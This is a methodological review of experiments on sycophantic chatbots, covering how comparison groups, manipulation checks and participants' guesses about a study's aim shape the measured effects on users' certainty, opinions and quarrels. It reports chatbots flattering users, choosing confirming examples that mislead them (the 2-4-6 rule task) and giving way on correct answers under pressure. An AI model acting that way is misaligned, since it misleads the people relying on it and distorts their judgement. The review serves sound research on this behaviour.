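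The result was also fairly consistent across tasks, with a negative estimate in 25 of the 30. The narrowing was significant at a lenient 10 per cent threshold in ten tasks, while only the task about coffee showed a significant widening. With 30 tasks and that threshold, chance alone would produce one or two significant results in each direction, which may well explain the coffee result but would not explain ten narrowings.

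The size of the narrowing is less certain than its direction. Three of the 30 tasks were yes-or-no decisions, where anything that makes people less predictable, including confusion, can make the two groups' answers more similar, because people who lean strongly towards "yes" can only move towards "no". When Conlon and Schwardmann replaced the choices in these tasks with participants' certainty about which option was better, the estimated narrowing fell from 0.21 to 0.13 standard deviations. About a third of the headline figure therefore depends on these three tasks. Confusion can't easily explain the rest, since participants who used the baseline chatbot made smaller errors on tasks with a correct answer (by 0.12 standard deviations).

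It is harder to say whether narrowing is an improvement when a task has no correct answer. A person who leans towards generosity and then sends less hasn't corrected a mistake. Conlon and Schwardmann point out that, on subjective tasks, participants became 0.12 standard deviations more certain that they had chosen what was best for them. But the more sycophantic chatbot raised certainty more than the baseline did, while appearing to reduce errors less. A study that measured only certainty would have ranked the more sycophantic chatbot as the better adviser.

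Conlon and Schwardmann also asked participants whether they wanted the same chatbot or a different one for a later task, and carried out the choice for a random 1 per cent of them. About 65 per cent wanted the same one. The figure was 1.5 percentage points lower after the more sycophantic version, a difference that could be due to chance (p < 0.10). In Cheng and colleagues' live chat, people said they were more likely to return to the sycophantic chatbot. The results may differ partly because Conlon and Schwardmann asked for a choice and Cheng and colleagues asked for an intention, although a choice with a 1 per cent chance of being carried out is nearly hypothetical too. More likely, they differ because Cheng and colleagues' comparison chatbot told people they had behaved badly, while Conlon and Schwardmann's was already friendly.

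### Are quarrels different?

Results from dividing $3 with a stranger may not apply to a quarrel with a friend. A participant forms a leaning only a minute before the chat and has no pride invested in it. The chatbot can also help her by explaining the rules or catching a mistake in the tax calculation. The narrowing was 0.36 standard deviations among people who had got a comprehension question wrong and 0.19 among the rest, which is what one would expect if the chatbot was clearing up misunderstandings, although that difference could be chance (p = 0.14). Nora's quarrel has no rules for a chatbot to explain, and she was there, whereas the chatbot has only what she typed.

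Conlon and Schwardmann reply partly by citing the expert survey, in which most experts expected widening in these tasks. This is a fair defence against the charge that they chose tasks where everyone knew sycophancy would be harmless. It doesn't show that quarrels resemble the tasks, because experts who misjudged the effect of sycophancy on questions about tax bills might still be right about its effect on apologies.

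Their other reply is stronger. Several tasks involved moral choices, such as giving money away, contributing to a shared pot or redistributing a prize, and the narrowing was no smaller in these than in the others. If sycophancy did harm wherever the right answer is a matter of values, some sign of it should have appeared in these tasks. But the participants had not hurt anyone, so they could change their minds about a donation without admitting that they had done something wrong, and that admission is what makes an apology hard.

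Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy may have stronger effects in "identity-laden or ego-relevant domains", and cite Cheng and colleagues' results as suggestive evidence. So the two teams disagree less than their abstracts imply. Both found that more sycophancy pushes people towards the view they started with. Neither has tested whether an ordinary chatbot would do that to someone in a quarrel, compared with no chatbot.

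A donation experiment by Maier and colleagues also found a difference in ratings but not in paid choices. Participants decided on a donation after discussing it with a chatbot or another person, or after getting no advice. They judged the chatbots more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but also more sycophantic. The chatbots shared more facts and gave more reasons for their recommendations, but donations did not differ between the three conditions.

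The finding by Maier and colleagues is a reason not to treat "people found it convincing" as evidence that it changed what they did. It is weaker evidence about sycophancy, because the study compared chatbots with humans, who differ from them in many ways besides flattery, and did not vary how sycophantic the chatbots were. An adviser that sides with everyone could also leave the average donation unchanged by encouraging generous people to give more and reluctant people to give less. Conlon and Schwardmann could detect such a pattern because they asked people which way they were leaning before the chat.

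### Guessing a hidden rule

Batista and Griffiths found that an ordinary chatbot did much worse. They used a version of a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. Participants see the numbers 2-4-6 and try to guess the rule behind them. Many guess something like "even numbers rising by two", but the rule in this version was that all three numbers are even. A chatbot running on GPT-5.1 then showed them two more sequences, one at a time. After each, participants stated their current guess and rated how likely it was to be correct, from 0 to 100.

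The researchers were testing the idea that examples chosen to match a person's guess can mislead her. A person who asks an impartial source for examples will tend to get closer to the truth. If the source hears her guess first and picks examples to match it, she learns nothing about whether the guess is right, but she will still count them as support if she doesn't realise how the source picked them.

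An example with invented numbers shows how strong the illusion can be. Suppose 5 possible sequences fit "even numbers rising by two" and 20 fit "any even numbers", including the same 5. The chatbot shows 8-10-12. If it had picked at random from the sequences the true rule allows, the chance of seeing this one would be 1 in 5 under the narrow rule and 1 in 20 under the broad one, so seeing it would multiply the odds in favour of the narrow rule by four. Two such examples would turn even odds into 16 to 1, or 94 per cent confidence. The person's reasoning would be sound if the examples were random, but the chatbot chose them because they fitted her guess.

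Batista and Griffiths prove a more general version. Let d₀ be the first evidence a person sees, h a possible rule, and d₁ an example that the chatbot draws to fit whatever rule the person has guessed. If people's guesses follow the probabilities they have worked out from d₀, then

E[p(h | d₀, d₁)] = p(h | d₀).

After the chatbot's example, each person becomes surer of her own guess, but the average probability that many people give each rule stays the same, so the group makes no progress. This effect can occur without vanity or wishful thinking by the user, whereas some explanations of sycophancy depend on people wanting to hear that they are right.

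The experiment had 557 participants and five conditions. When the chatbot showed random sequences of even numbers, 29.5 per cent of participants found the rule, and average confidence in the guess fell by 56.8 points between the first round and the last. When GPT-5.1 ran the game with its default behaviour, 5.9 per cent found the rule and confidence rose by 5.4 points. A version instructed to confirm the user's guess gave similar results, with 8.4 per cent finding the rule and confidence rising by 9.5 points.

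Some of the planned comparisons were less clear. Participants whose chatbot deliberately contradicted their guess found the rule 14.1 per cent of the time, compared with 8.4 per cent for those whose chatbot confirmed it, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.143). The larger difference, between the default chatbot and random sequences, came from an exploratory comparison. More people also dropped out of the random-sequence condition, where 16.1 per cent gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8 per cent in the confirming condition. Dropouts are unlikely to explain the whole difference in how often participants found the rule. If a fifth of the random-sequence group had left and all of them would have failed, the group's success rate would still be about 24 per cent, four times that of the default group.

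Random sequences are a demanding comparison because random examples from the true rule are close to ideal evidence for this puzzle, and few people looking into a hunch have anything like them. Batista and Griffiths did not include a group that worked without a chatbot. Wason's participants mostly proposed sequences that fitted their guesses, so people working alone might have done no better than those with the default chatbot. The experiment shows that the chatbot left out useful evidence, but not whether people did worse with it than they would have alone.

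A fifth group talked to a chatbot instructed to validate participants enthusiastically and make them feel intelligent. In that group, 11.8 per cent found the rule, a higher rate than with the default chatbot, though the numbers are small. Praise seems to matter less here than the choice of evidence. Conlon and Schwardmann similarly found that the share of supporting arguments in a conversation predicted its effect on choices better than flattery did. The choice of evidence may also explain why their ordinary chatbot helped and the one here didn't. Theirs leaned towards the user, but 38 per cent of its points supported the other side.

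### What people say they did weeks later

In July 2025, Luettgau and colleagues recruited 2,302 British adults through Prolific for a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Most participants discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 95 per cent of them reported in a questionnaire what they had done since.

Of the people who had discussed a problem, 75.6 per cent said they had followed the chatbot's advice, but so did 59.5 per cent of the hobby group, whose chatbot had not been instructed to give any. Even the difference of 16 percentage points is hard to interpret, because following advice to try a new board game is different from following advice to talk to a difficult manager.

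People can also follow advice that made no difference to what they did. If Nora was already going to ring her friend on Sunday and a chatbot tells her to, she can truthfully say afterwards that she followed its advice. To find out how many calls the chatbot caused, researchers would need to know how many people like her ring without talking to one, but everyone in this study talked to a chatbot.

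One comparison avoids these problems. The researchers randomly gave some of the advice-giving chatbots access to participants' personal details and questionnaire answers. With this access, 77.7 per cent of participants said they had followed the advice, compared with 73.6 per cent without it. Both groups discussed the same kinds of problem and later answered the same question, so personalisation probably did affect what people did, or at least what they said they did.

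Participants' intention to follow the advice, stated straight after the chat, strongly predicted whether they later reported following it. This gives only limited support to studies that measure intentions alone, because the same person supplied both answers, and someone who remembers saying she would act has a reason to report that she did. Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have misremembered or given the answer that made them look good.

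The study did not vary how sycophantic the chatbot was. Another model scored the transcripts for sycophancy, and the overall scores showed no clear relation to whether people followed the advice. When the score was split into parts after the fact, flattery and approval-seeking by the chatbot were associated with people following the advice more. It is unclear whether the chatbot's behaviour caused this, because people who fish for compliments may get more of them and may also be more eager to please a researcher.

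Following the advice didn't leave people measurably better off than chatting about hobbies did. Well-being, a combined score from several questionnaires, was slightly lower in the advice groups straight after the conversation, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up (−0.02, 95 per cent interval −0.07 to 0.04). Around 6 to 8 per cent of participants in each condition got noticeably worse on short screening tests for depression or anxiety, and the rates were very similar whether they had discussed a problem or a hobby.

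These null results are evidence against large effects, good or bad, from one ordinary conversation. They can't show that bad advice is harmless, because the researchers removed replies that a detection model flagged as harmful before participants saw them. They also cover only effects on the participants, not on the friends and relatives involved in their problems.

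## What the sycophantic chatbot is compared with

Suppose researchers ask people like Nora to rate how far they were in the right, from 1 to 7. People who talked to a challenging chatbot average 3.0, people who talked to a sycophantic one average 5.0, and people who talked to no chatbot average 4.6 (all three figures are invented). A study with only the two chatbots would report that sycophancy raised self-rightness by 2.0 points. The no-chat group shows where those points come from:

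5.0 − 3.0 = (5.0 − 4.6) + (4.6 − 3.0) = 0.4 + 1.6

Affirmation raised the score by 0.4 and criticism lowered it by 1.6, so criticism accounts for four fifths of "the effect of sycophancy". The same data would support the conclusion that criticism from a chatbot makes people humbler.

The split also depends on which baseline researchers use. A fourth group might use a chatbot that takes no side and average 4.2, because typing out a quarrel and reading about both sides makes people a little less sure of themselves. Relative to that average, affirmation adds 0.8 and criticism subtracts 1.2. Both baselines give correct results, but 4.6 is the reference point for the effect on someone who would otherwise have consulted nobody, while 4.2 is the reference point for what affirmation adds to a conversation the person would have had anyway.

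### The missing baseline in the quarrel experiments

Cheng and colleagues compared affirming replies with disapproving ones. They list the lack of a neutral baseline as a limitation, explaining that people often took "neutral" replies as implicit approval.

A neutrally worded reply doesn't always have a neutral effect. If Nora asks whether she was wrong to cancel, and the chatbot answers that plans change and that both friends have needs, she may mainly notice that it didn't blame her.

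Without a baseline, we can't tell how much of the difference in the live-chat study comes from the sycophantic chatbot's affirmation and how much from the other chatbot's disapproval. Participants who talked to the disapproving chatbot rated themselves about 4.2 for being in the right, and those who talked to the sycophantic one about 5.2. If similar people would have given 4.4 without any chat, affirmation accounts for 0.8 of the one-point gap, but if they would have given 5.0, it accounts for only 0.2. The midpoint of the scale can't serve as the baseline, because people don't necessarily start out thinking that the blame is evenly shared.

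The comparison Cheng and colleagues chose is defensible. In their vignettes, Reddit users had judged the poster to be at fault, so the disapproving reply was arguably what a good adviser would have written. If so, the difference between the groups is the effect of getting a flattering verdict instead of a sound one, and the influence of the criticism is rightly part of that effect. A developer deciding whether to make a model franker would want to know how large it is.

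The defence is weaker for the live chat, where there was no outside verdict on the quarrels. Cheng and colleagues found that, on everyday advice questions, people who gave a clear verdict endorsed the asker's action 39 per cent of the time. A chatbot instructed to disapprove of everyone is therefore a poor substitute for the advice Nora would have got from a friend.

### Building a chatbot that takes no side

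Ibrahim and colleagues wanted to isolate affirmation, so they needed a neutral chatbot. Omitting instructions to flatter wasn't enough, because ordinary models already tend to side with the user. The researchers first had GPT-4o write a reply under a *system prompt* (the hidden instructions a model receives before a conversation) that didn't specify a stance. A second call to a language model then removed any remaining validating or affirming language.

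For Nora, the first step might produce "It makes sense that you needed rest. Your friend had also spent weeks planning the dinner." The second step would cut the first sentence.

The researchers needed only one prompt to create the sycophantic version. For the challenging version, they used the neutral system prompt and added a hidden exchange in which a user asks the model to point out contradictions and flaws in reasoning. All three versions had the same instructions on tone, formatting and conversational style.

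The neutral chatbot is a more informative comparison than a disapproving one, but it does more than withhold affirmation. It was designed to present several perspectives, so Nora would read about her friend's weeks of planning, which she might not have thought about on her own. A gap between the sycophantic and neutral groups could come from the affirmation, from hearing less about the other side, or from both. The second step also removes affirmation that the user deserves. If the friend had been unreasonable, an accurate chatbot would say so and the neutral one would not.

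In an additional preregistered study with 1,099 participants, Ibrahim and colleagues used this comparison to test whether a sycophantic chatbot gives people a lower opinion of those they quarrel with. That could have explained why people with the sycophantic chatbot were less satisfied with their social lives in the three-week trial. The results didn't support this explanation. After a single conversation, people who had used the sycophantic chatbot blamed the other person no more than those who had used the neutral one, and were no worse at taking the other person's perspective.

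This is hard to reconcile with the results in *Science*, even though Cheng and Lee worked on both papers. Sample size probably doesn't explain the difference. If the 1,099 people were split evenly between two chatbots, the study had an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect as small as d = 0.17, and the live-chat effect on people's sense of being in the right was about d = 0.64.

The choice of comparison could explain the results if most of the earlier effect came from the criticism. But the studies also measured different outcomes. Nora could come to feel more in the right without blaming her friend any more than before, for instance if she decided that nobody did anything wrong. To find out which explanation is correct, researchers would have to ask people who had used a neutral chatbot the same questions about rightness and repair that Cheng and colleagues asked. One hint comes from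 the three-week trial, where the sycophantic group felt more certain of their views than the challenging group but not significantly more certain than the neutral group.

Other effects remain when the sycophantic chatbot is compared with a neutral one. In a study of 391 people who discussed a personal situation, Ibrahim and colleagues found that the sycophantic chatbot scored higher for emotional support (d = 0.54) and for validation and recognition of the user's strengths (d = 0.73). In another study, of 592 people, those who had used the sycophantic chatbot expected to need more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand them (d = 0.18), and were more inclined to feel they had already talked the matter through enough (d = 0.26). So there is good evidence that affirmation by itself changes how people feel about a conversation, but much less evidence that it changes who they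 think was to blame.

### Political opinions and a chat about pets

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments, with 3,285 participants in total, on gun control, abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. The design separated affirmation from criticism. In the first experiment, as described in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026), 1,083 Americans talked to GPT-4o. The chatbot had instructions to validate one group's views on gun control and to question another's, and it had no special instructions for a third group. A control group talked to it about owning cats and dogs. All participants rated their opinion on gun control, and their certainty about it, before and after the conversation.

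People in the control group also spend a few minutes chatting with a chatbot, but about pets, so any effect of chatting itself is the same for everyone. This design also means the researchers don't have to decide what an impartial reply about gun control would look like. However, the control group doesn't think about gun control during the chat, so it can't show what people would conclude after thinking about the issue alone.

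Rathje and colleagues report in their abstract that the sycophantic chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while the disagreeable one made them less so. *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) quotes figures from the preprint. Compared with the control group, extremity rose by 2.68 percentage points with the sycophantic chatbot and fell by 2.28 with the disagreeable one, and the sycophantic chatbot raised certainty by 4.04 points. If both extremity figures are relative to the control group, the two chatbots differ by 4.96 points, so comparing only the chatbots would have made sycophancy's effect on extremity look nearly twice as large.

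Press reports differ on the other half of the result. Futurism's *Evidence Grows That AI Chatbots Are Dunning-Kruger Machines* reports that the disagreeable chatbot lowered neither extremity nor certainty relative to the control group. The researchers' abstract is the better source, but the conflict is a reason not to rely heavily on the 54 per cent figure.

Iyer reports that the chatbot without special instructions did not significantly increase extremity, although the researchers had predicted that it would. This result bears most directly on ordinary use. It does not rule out a small increase, but the clear increase came from a chatbot instructed to validate people.

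In the third experiment, with 1,183 participants, the researchers split the sycophantic and disagreeable groups again, so that some chatbots supplied facts and others only validated or disagreed. The sycophantic chatbot produced more extreme attitudes than the disagreeable one when both supplied facts, but Iyer reports no difference when neither did. Validation made the conversations more enjoyable. So "sycophancy" in the first experiment seems to have mixed one-sided facts, which changed opinions, with validation, which made people like the chatbot.

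The preprint *AI-Supported Information Seeking* similarly found that biased information had a strong effect on attitudes, but it also found a smaller, statistically significant separate effect of sycophancy. Its experiment independently varied whether the information people received was for or against ranked-choice voting and whether the tone was neutral or highly sycophantic. Many people know little about ranked-choice voting, so tone may have more influence there than on abortion or gun control, where most people made up their minds long ago.

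### Adding sycophancy to an ordinary chatbot

Researchers can also make an ordinary chatbot more sycophantic and see what changes, instead of comparing a sycophantic chatbot with a critical or neutral one. Naveed and Fain (2026) did this in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* with four GPT-5.4-mini personas. The baseline persona had no special instructions. The objective persona was instructed to put accuracy ahead of agreement, the soft-sycophantic persona to affirm people before gently raising any concern, and the hard-sycophantic persona to agree with people even when they were wrong.

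They first ran the personas through published tests, then recruited people through Prolific for two studies. In one, 200 participants each discussed three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard. In the other, 198 participants wrote two emails, got feedback from the chatbot and revised them. The table gives some of the results.

| | Objective | Baseline | Soft-sycophantic | Hard-sycophantic |
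|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers correct after repeated challenges | 81.9% | 59.6% | 44.7% | 8.7% |
| Conflicts in which it took both parties' side when each told the story | 19.4% | 24.6% | 40.7% | 62.7% |
| Discussions after which the participant's opinion changed | 36.1% | 37.7% | 35.7% | 38.9% |
| Discussions after which the participant's confidence fell | 13.9% | 3.6% | 7.0% | 9.7% |
| Gain in email quality after feedback, on a 0–5 scale | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.24 |

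The personas behaved very differently in the tests, but participants changed their opinions at similar rates with all four (p = 0.671). With about 50 people and 150 discussions per persona, the margin of error on the difference between any two is at least 11 percentage points, so the study could have missed a smaller difference.

"How often opinions changed" also counts movement in either direction, so the rates could be identical if one chatbot made moderate people firmer and another made firm people more moderate. There are signs of this in the data, where opinions moved away from the neutral point in 19.0 per cent of discussions with the objective persona, compared with 26.4 to 28.3 per cent with the other three. Naveed and Fain present these figures as descriptive, but the direction matches what Rathje and colleagues found with their disagreeable chatbot.

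The confidence results are suggestive too. Average changes in confidence did not differ significantly between personas, but the odds of a fall in confidence were about five times as high with the objective persona as with the baseline. The overall test for such falls was not quite significant after correction for the number of outcomes (p = 0.056).

Final email quality did not differ significantly either (p = 0.959), but this result is more informative. The 95 per cent interval for the soft-sycophantic persona compared with the baseline is −0.12 to +0.20 points, so a large difference is unlikely. But the average email improved by only 0.30 points between drafts, so a difference of 0.20 would still be sizeable by comparison. People added about 15 words to their emails with the objective persona and about 7 with the soft-sycophantic one, but the extra words had no measurable benefit.

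The email study may also have been a weak test of sycophancy. For this task, Naveed and Fain also told every persona to identify problems with grammar, organisation and tone, which conflicts with the hard-sycophantic persona's instruction never to correct the user directly. The published tests covered the personas without these added instructions, so a high sycophancy score in those tests does not guarantee that the chatbot flattered participants about their emails.

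### Preferred to what?

Participants liked the objective persona least. On five-point scales, they rated it 0.78 points below the baseline for respect, 0.64 for satisfaction and 0.52 for trust. But neither sycophantic persona scored significantly higher than the baseline on any of the three.

Claims that people prefer sycophancy depend on what the sycophantic chatbot is compared with, just as claims about its effects do. Cheng and colleagues' participants preferred a chatbot that affirmed them to one that disapproved. When Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots, 54.6 per cent picked the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. But Naveed and Fain, like Conlon and Schwardmann, found no clear preference for extra sycophancy over an ordinary chatbot, probably because an ordinary chatbot is already agreeable. The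 baseline persona took the user's stated view on 72 to 80 per cent of test questions, whereas a neutral one would do so on 50 per cent.

This affects Cheng and colleagues' argument that developers have little reason to curb sycophancy because it encourages people to use the product. The ratings of the objective persona support that argument, since people may well use a chatbot less if its developer makes it blunter. The ratings don't support the stronger claim that developers can gain users by making chatbots more flattering than they already are.

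### What else the instructions change

It is also unclear how much of the objective persona's unpopularity came from disagreement. It was instructed to skip unnecessary praise, keep answers short and admit uncertainty, while the sycophantic personas were instructed to be warm and hide doubt. Someone who gave the objective persona a low score for respect might have been reacting to its curt style, and would perhaps have accepted the same disagreement from a friendlier chatbot. Naveed and Fain acknowledge that their prompts did not control agreement and conversational style independently, so they can't tell which one accounts for the ratings.

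Almost any system prompt that changes how sycophantic a chatbot is will also change its replies in other ways to some degree. Ibrahim and colleagues gave all their chatbots the same instructions on tone, but a step that deletes affirming sentences probably also makes replies shorter and cooler. In Cheng and colleagues' vignettes, warmth made little difference to people's judgements, but in an exploratory analysis the sycophantic replies were significantly less likely than the disapproving ones to mention the other person's perspective.

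Varying these features together is reasonable if the aim is to estimate how real flattering chatbots affect people. Such chatbots are probably warm and leave out the friend's side of the story, so an experiment that removed those features would study something nobody encounters. The design is a problem when researchers say which feature causes the effect or recommend a remedy. If Nora is swayed because the chatbot never mentioned her friend's weeks of planning, a developer could have it mention them and keep the kind words. That fix would do little if the kind words are what sway her.

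Researchers can also make the chatbot too sycophantic or not sycophantic enough. The hard-sycophantic persona gave way on nearly everything under pressure, ending with 8.7 per cent of answers correct compared with 59.6 per cent for the baseline, so its results are weak evidence about products people use. The unprompted GPT-4o in Rathje and colleagues' study seems to have been too mildly sycophantic to shift political extremity measurably. Cheng and colleagues' sycophantic live chatbot endorsed users about as often as commercial models do, so by that measure their live study comes close to comparing an ordinary chatbot with a disapproving one.

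The behaviour of an "ordinary chatbot" also changes over time. Ibrahim and colleagues ran their experiments between January and April 2026 on a version of GPT-4o from November 2024. Such changes matter less when a study compares sycophantic and neutral versions, because the researchers set the behaviour of both. But a result about default behaviour applies to a particular model on a particular date, and the developer can change that model at any time.

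### Checking that the manipulation worked

A *manipulation check* tests whether each group in a study received the treatment the researchers intended. To check this, Ibrahim and colleagues ran the chatbots through benchmark tests before the study, had a language model judge a sample of the study conversations, and asked participants how much the chatbot had validated or challenged them.

Each kind of check can miss something. A chatbot may behave differently with a real person than on a benchmark, as the conflicting instructions in the email study illustrate. A language model judging transcripts can count affirming statements, but it can't tell whether Nora felt affirmed. Only participants know that, and asking them can reveal that a carefully neutral reply comes across as approval. But a participant who enjoyed the chat may rate it highly on everything, so her ratings partly measure how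 much she liked it.

Passing the check shows that the chatbots differed in how much they affirmed people, but not that they were alike in other ways. To show that, researchers also need to measure things that should not differ, such as warmth, reply length and the number of facts. The questionnaire by Rehani and colleagues helps with part of this because it scores uncritical agreement separately from excitement.

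Dropping participants who didn't notice that their chatbot was sycophantic would undo the random assignment. People who had behaved well might see the chatbot's support as accurate, and removing them from the sycophantic group alone would leave it with a larger share of people who were at fault.

### Choosing a comparison

The right comparison depends on the question.

| Comparison | What the difference includes | What it can answer |
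|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic and disapproving chatbots | Affirmation and criticism together | Does it matter which side a chatbot takes? |
| Sycophantic and neutral chatbots | Affirmation, plus hearing less about other perspectives | Does sycophancy have any effect? |
| More sycophantic and default chatbots | Only the sycophancy added to ordinary behaviour | Would making today's chatbots more sycophantic matter? |
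| Default chatbot and no chat | Everything an ordinary chatbot does, including giving useful information | Does using today's chatbots change people? |

No comparison in the table shows by itself whether the effect is harmful over time.

A study could include all of these groups, as Conlon and Schwardmann did with three of them, but small differences take many participants to detect. If the invented scores from the start of this section had a standard deviation of 1.5, the 2.0-point gap between the sycophantic and challenging chatbots would be d = 1.33, and researchers would need about 10 people per group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. The 0.4-point gap between the sycophantic chatbot and no chat would be d = 0.27, which would require about 220 per group. If researchers planned for the large gap and then added a no-chat group of the same size, they would probably find no significant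 effect of affirmation, even though it had raised scores by 0.4 points.

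## Participants who guess what the study is about

Suppose Nora joins a study in which she rates how far she was in the right in a quarrel, discusses it with a chatbot, and then repeats the rating. The chatbot takes her side in every reply. When she is asked for the second rating, she can probably guess that the researchers want to know whether its agreement has affected her. If her rating goes from 5 to 6, the chatbot may have persuaded her, or she may be giving the researchers what she thinks they want.

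*On the social psychology of the psychological experiment* (Orne, 1962) uses the term *demand characteristics* for all the cues that convey a study's hypothesis to participants. These cues include what participants hear when they sign up, the setting, the researcher's manner and the procedure itself. Orne wrote that if people take a test twice with a treatment in between, "even the dullest college student is aware that some change is expected".

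Orne thought that most participants want to be useful to science and will put up with a lot to do so. Acquaintances who had agreed to do him a favour typically asked "Why?" when told to do five push-ups, while people who had agreed to take part in an experiment asked "Where?" In another trial, people were told to add up rows of random digits and tear each finished sheet into at least 32 pieces, and they tended to carry on for several hours. These were informal, in-person trials with three or four people per group, so they are weak evidence of how large the problem is in an online study of chatbots.

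### Four ways to distort a rating

A participant who guesses what the study is about might shift her answer toward what she thinks the researchers expect, to please them, or she might resist. Orne suspected that cues about a researcher's expectations influence participants most when they aren't obvious, and that people who become fully aware of those expectations overcorrect in an effort to be honest. A chatbot that agrees with everything could easily make the expectations obvious enough to cause this overcorrection.

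A participant might answer 5 again because she ticked 5 ten minutes earlier and doesn't want to look fickle. Or she might take the chatbot's verdict on her quarrel as the researchers' own, which would be reasonable because a university invited her and the chatbot appears inside the university's survey.

| What the participant does | Rating of being in the right after a sycophantic chat | The same rating after a challenging chat | Measured gap between the groups |
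|---|---|---|---|
| Pleases the researchers | Too high | Too low | Too wide |
| Resists the apparent aim | Too low | Too high | Too narrow |
| Stays consistent with her first answer | Too close to the first answer | Too close to the first answer | Too narrow |
| Hears the chatbot as the researchers' voice | Too high | Too low | Too wide |

Demand characteristics can hide an effect as well as create one, so a critic who says a result is "just demand" needs to say which process is at work. Asking participants may not reveal which. After long interviews with his own participants, Orne concluded that their responses were largely not conscious.

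Hearing the chatbot as the researchers' voice may also not always be a bias. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) point out that an experimenter sometimes stands in for a real authority, such as an employer, and the study should then measure the wish to comply as well. People may also defer to commercial chatbots in ordinary life. Only the extra deference that comes from the university's name is a bias, and nobody knows how large that is.

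### Why random assignment doesn't remove the problem

Random assignment spreads eager-to-please people evenly across the groups. But the groups then talk to different chatbots, which give them different cues. de Quidt and colleagues break down the measured difference in a way that, for a sycophantic and a neutral chatbot, comes to this:

measured difference = true effect + (distortion in the sycophantic group − distortion in the neutral group)

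Suppose the true effect on Nora's rating is 0.4 points. If people added 0.3 points out of politeness to their ratings of both chatbots, the distortions would cancel and the study would correctly report 0.4. If they did this only for the sycophantic chatbot, the study would report 0.7, and a larger sample would make that estimate more precise without removing the error.

Keeping the name of the condition from participants does little to stop them guessing what the study is about. In a drug trial, researchers can make the placebo look like the drug, but a chatbot's behaviour is the treatment, and participants have to see it. In the manipulation check by Ibrahim and colleagues, participants' ratings confirmed that the versions differed as intended, which also means that participants could tell how their chatbot was behaving.

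Participants who use only one version of the chatbot are somewhat less likely to guess what the study is about. They may not know that other versions exist, and a chatbot that agrees with them may simply seem friendly.

### How exposed each design is

In an *after-only* design, like the live chat by Cheng and colleagues, participants give their ratings only once, at the end. They have no earlier answer to defend, and they don't see a repeated question, which could suggest that their answer should change. The purpose of the live chat still isn't well hidden, because participants are asked who was right immediately after discussing it for eight rounds.

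A *before-and-after* design reveals more about the study's purpose than an after-only design but needs fewer participants. If first and second ratings correlate at 0.8, adjusting for the first rating means the study needs only about 36 per cent as many people (1 − 0.8² = 0.36). Naveed and Fain used this design for their policy discussions. For each of three topics in a row, participants rated their opinion and their confidence, exchanged up to seven messages with the chatbot, and rated both again. By the second topic, they knew they would be asked for a second rating. With every persona, opinions stayed the same in more than 60 per cent of discussions. Participants may have had stable views on plastic bans and four-day weeks, or they may have remembered and repeated their first answers.

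Rathje and colleagues also asked for ratings before and after the chat, but they had a control group that talked about pets. Since everyone went through the same sequence, the wish to stay consistent should have been roughly equal across groups. The wish to please would still have affected the groups differently, because participants who chatted about cats had no hint about which way to shift their ratings on gun control.

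Survey researchers disagree about how much asking the same question before and after a treatment distorts the results. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston concluded in 2021 that this worry was mostly unfounded and recommended before-and-after designs whenever possible. *repeated measure designs in survey experiments* objects that their conclusion rests on six experiments, all with convenience samples of fairly professional survey-takers. Sycophancy researchers could test for distortion by asking only a random half of participants for a rating before they use the chatbot. If the chatbot's effect is the same in both halves, the first rating did not distort it.

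Within-person designs, in which each participant tries several versions, give participants the most clues about what a study is testing. Ibrahim and colleagues used one to compare people's preferences among three chatbots. The chatbots were unlabelled and came in random order, but anyone who chats with all three in a row will notice how they differ. It is unclear, though, which choice participants would think was helpful to the researchers. Some might have picked the challenging chatbot to look sensible, in which case the majority for the sycophantic one would understate its appeal.

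In the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, each participant used one chatbot and answered questions after every session and again each week. If the repeated surveys had made participants increasingly eager to please, several ratings should have risen together. Only the feeling that the chatbot understood them grew, while other ratings, such as certainty, stayed flat or fell slightly. Demand effects also don't easily explain why the sycophantic group became less satisfied with their social lives than the neutral group, because few participants would guess that a kind chatbot was supposed to make their friends seem worse.

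### How large the effects of demand are

de Quidt and colleagues measured demand by creating it on purpose. In seven online experiments with about 19,000 participants, they gave people one of eleven standard tasks, such as dividing money with a stranger, choosing a risky investment or pressing keys for ten minutes. In the "weak" version, they told some people that they expected participants to give, invest or work more than they normally would, and told others that they expected less. In the "strong" version, they told people that they would "do us a favor" by doing more, or by doing less.

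People who heard "more" and people who heard "less" differed by an average of 0.13 standard deviations with the weak wording and 0.6 with the strong wording. If the cues in an ordinary study are no stronger than these messages, the average answer people would have given without any cues lies between the averages of the two groups. De Quidt and colleagues think even the weak wording is probably more informative than the hints in a typical study.

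The same method gives limits on a difference between two groups. Researchers get the lower limit by asking for less from the treatment group and more from the comparison group, and the upper limit by doing the opposite. For the effect of pay on key-pressing, the limits were 0.67 and 0.75 standard deviations with the weak wording, and 0.23 and 1.21 with the strong wording. Even the lowest of these limits is above zero, which indicates that paying people made them work harder.

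Nobody has published such limits for the main sycophancy results, but they can be estimated roughly. If the average gaps also applied to those studies, and each group's answer lay midway between its two limits, the range would be the reported effect plus or minus 0.13 or 0.6, depending on which gap is used.

| Result | Reported effect (d) | Range with weak demand | Range with strong demand |
|---|---|---|---|
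| Feeling in the right, imagined conflict (study 2a) | about 1.2 | 1.07 to 1.33 | 0.6 to 1.8 |
| Willingness to repair, imagined conflict (study 2a) | about 0.9 | 0.77 to 1.03 | 0.3 to 1.5 |
| Feeling in the right, live chat | about 0.64 | 0.51 to 0.77 | 0.04 to 1.24 |
| Willingness to repair, live chat | about 0.26 | 0.13 to 0.39 | −0.34 to 0.86 |
| Expected effort to be understood by a friend, partner or relative, compared with a neutral chatbot | 0.18 | 0.05 to 0.31 | −0.42 to 0.78 |

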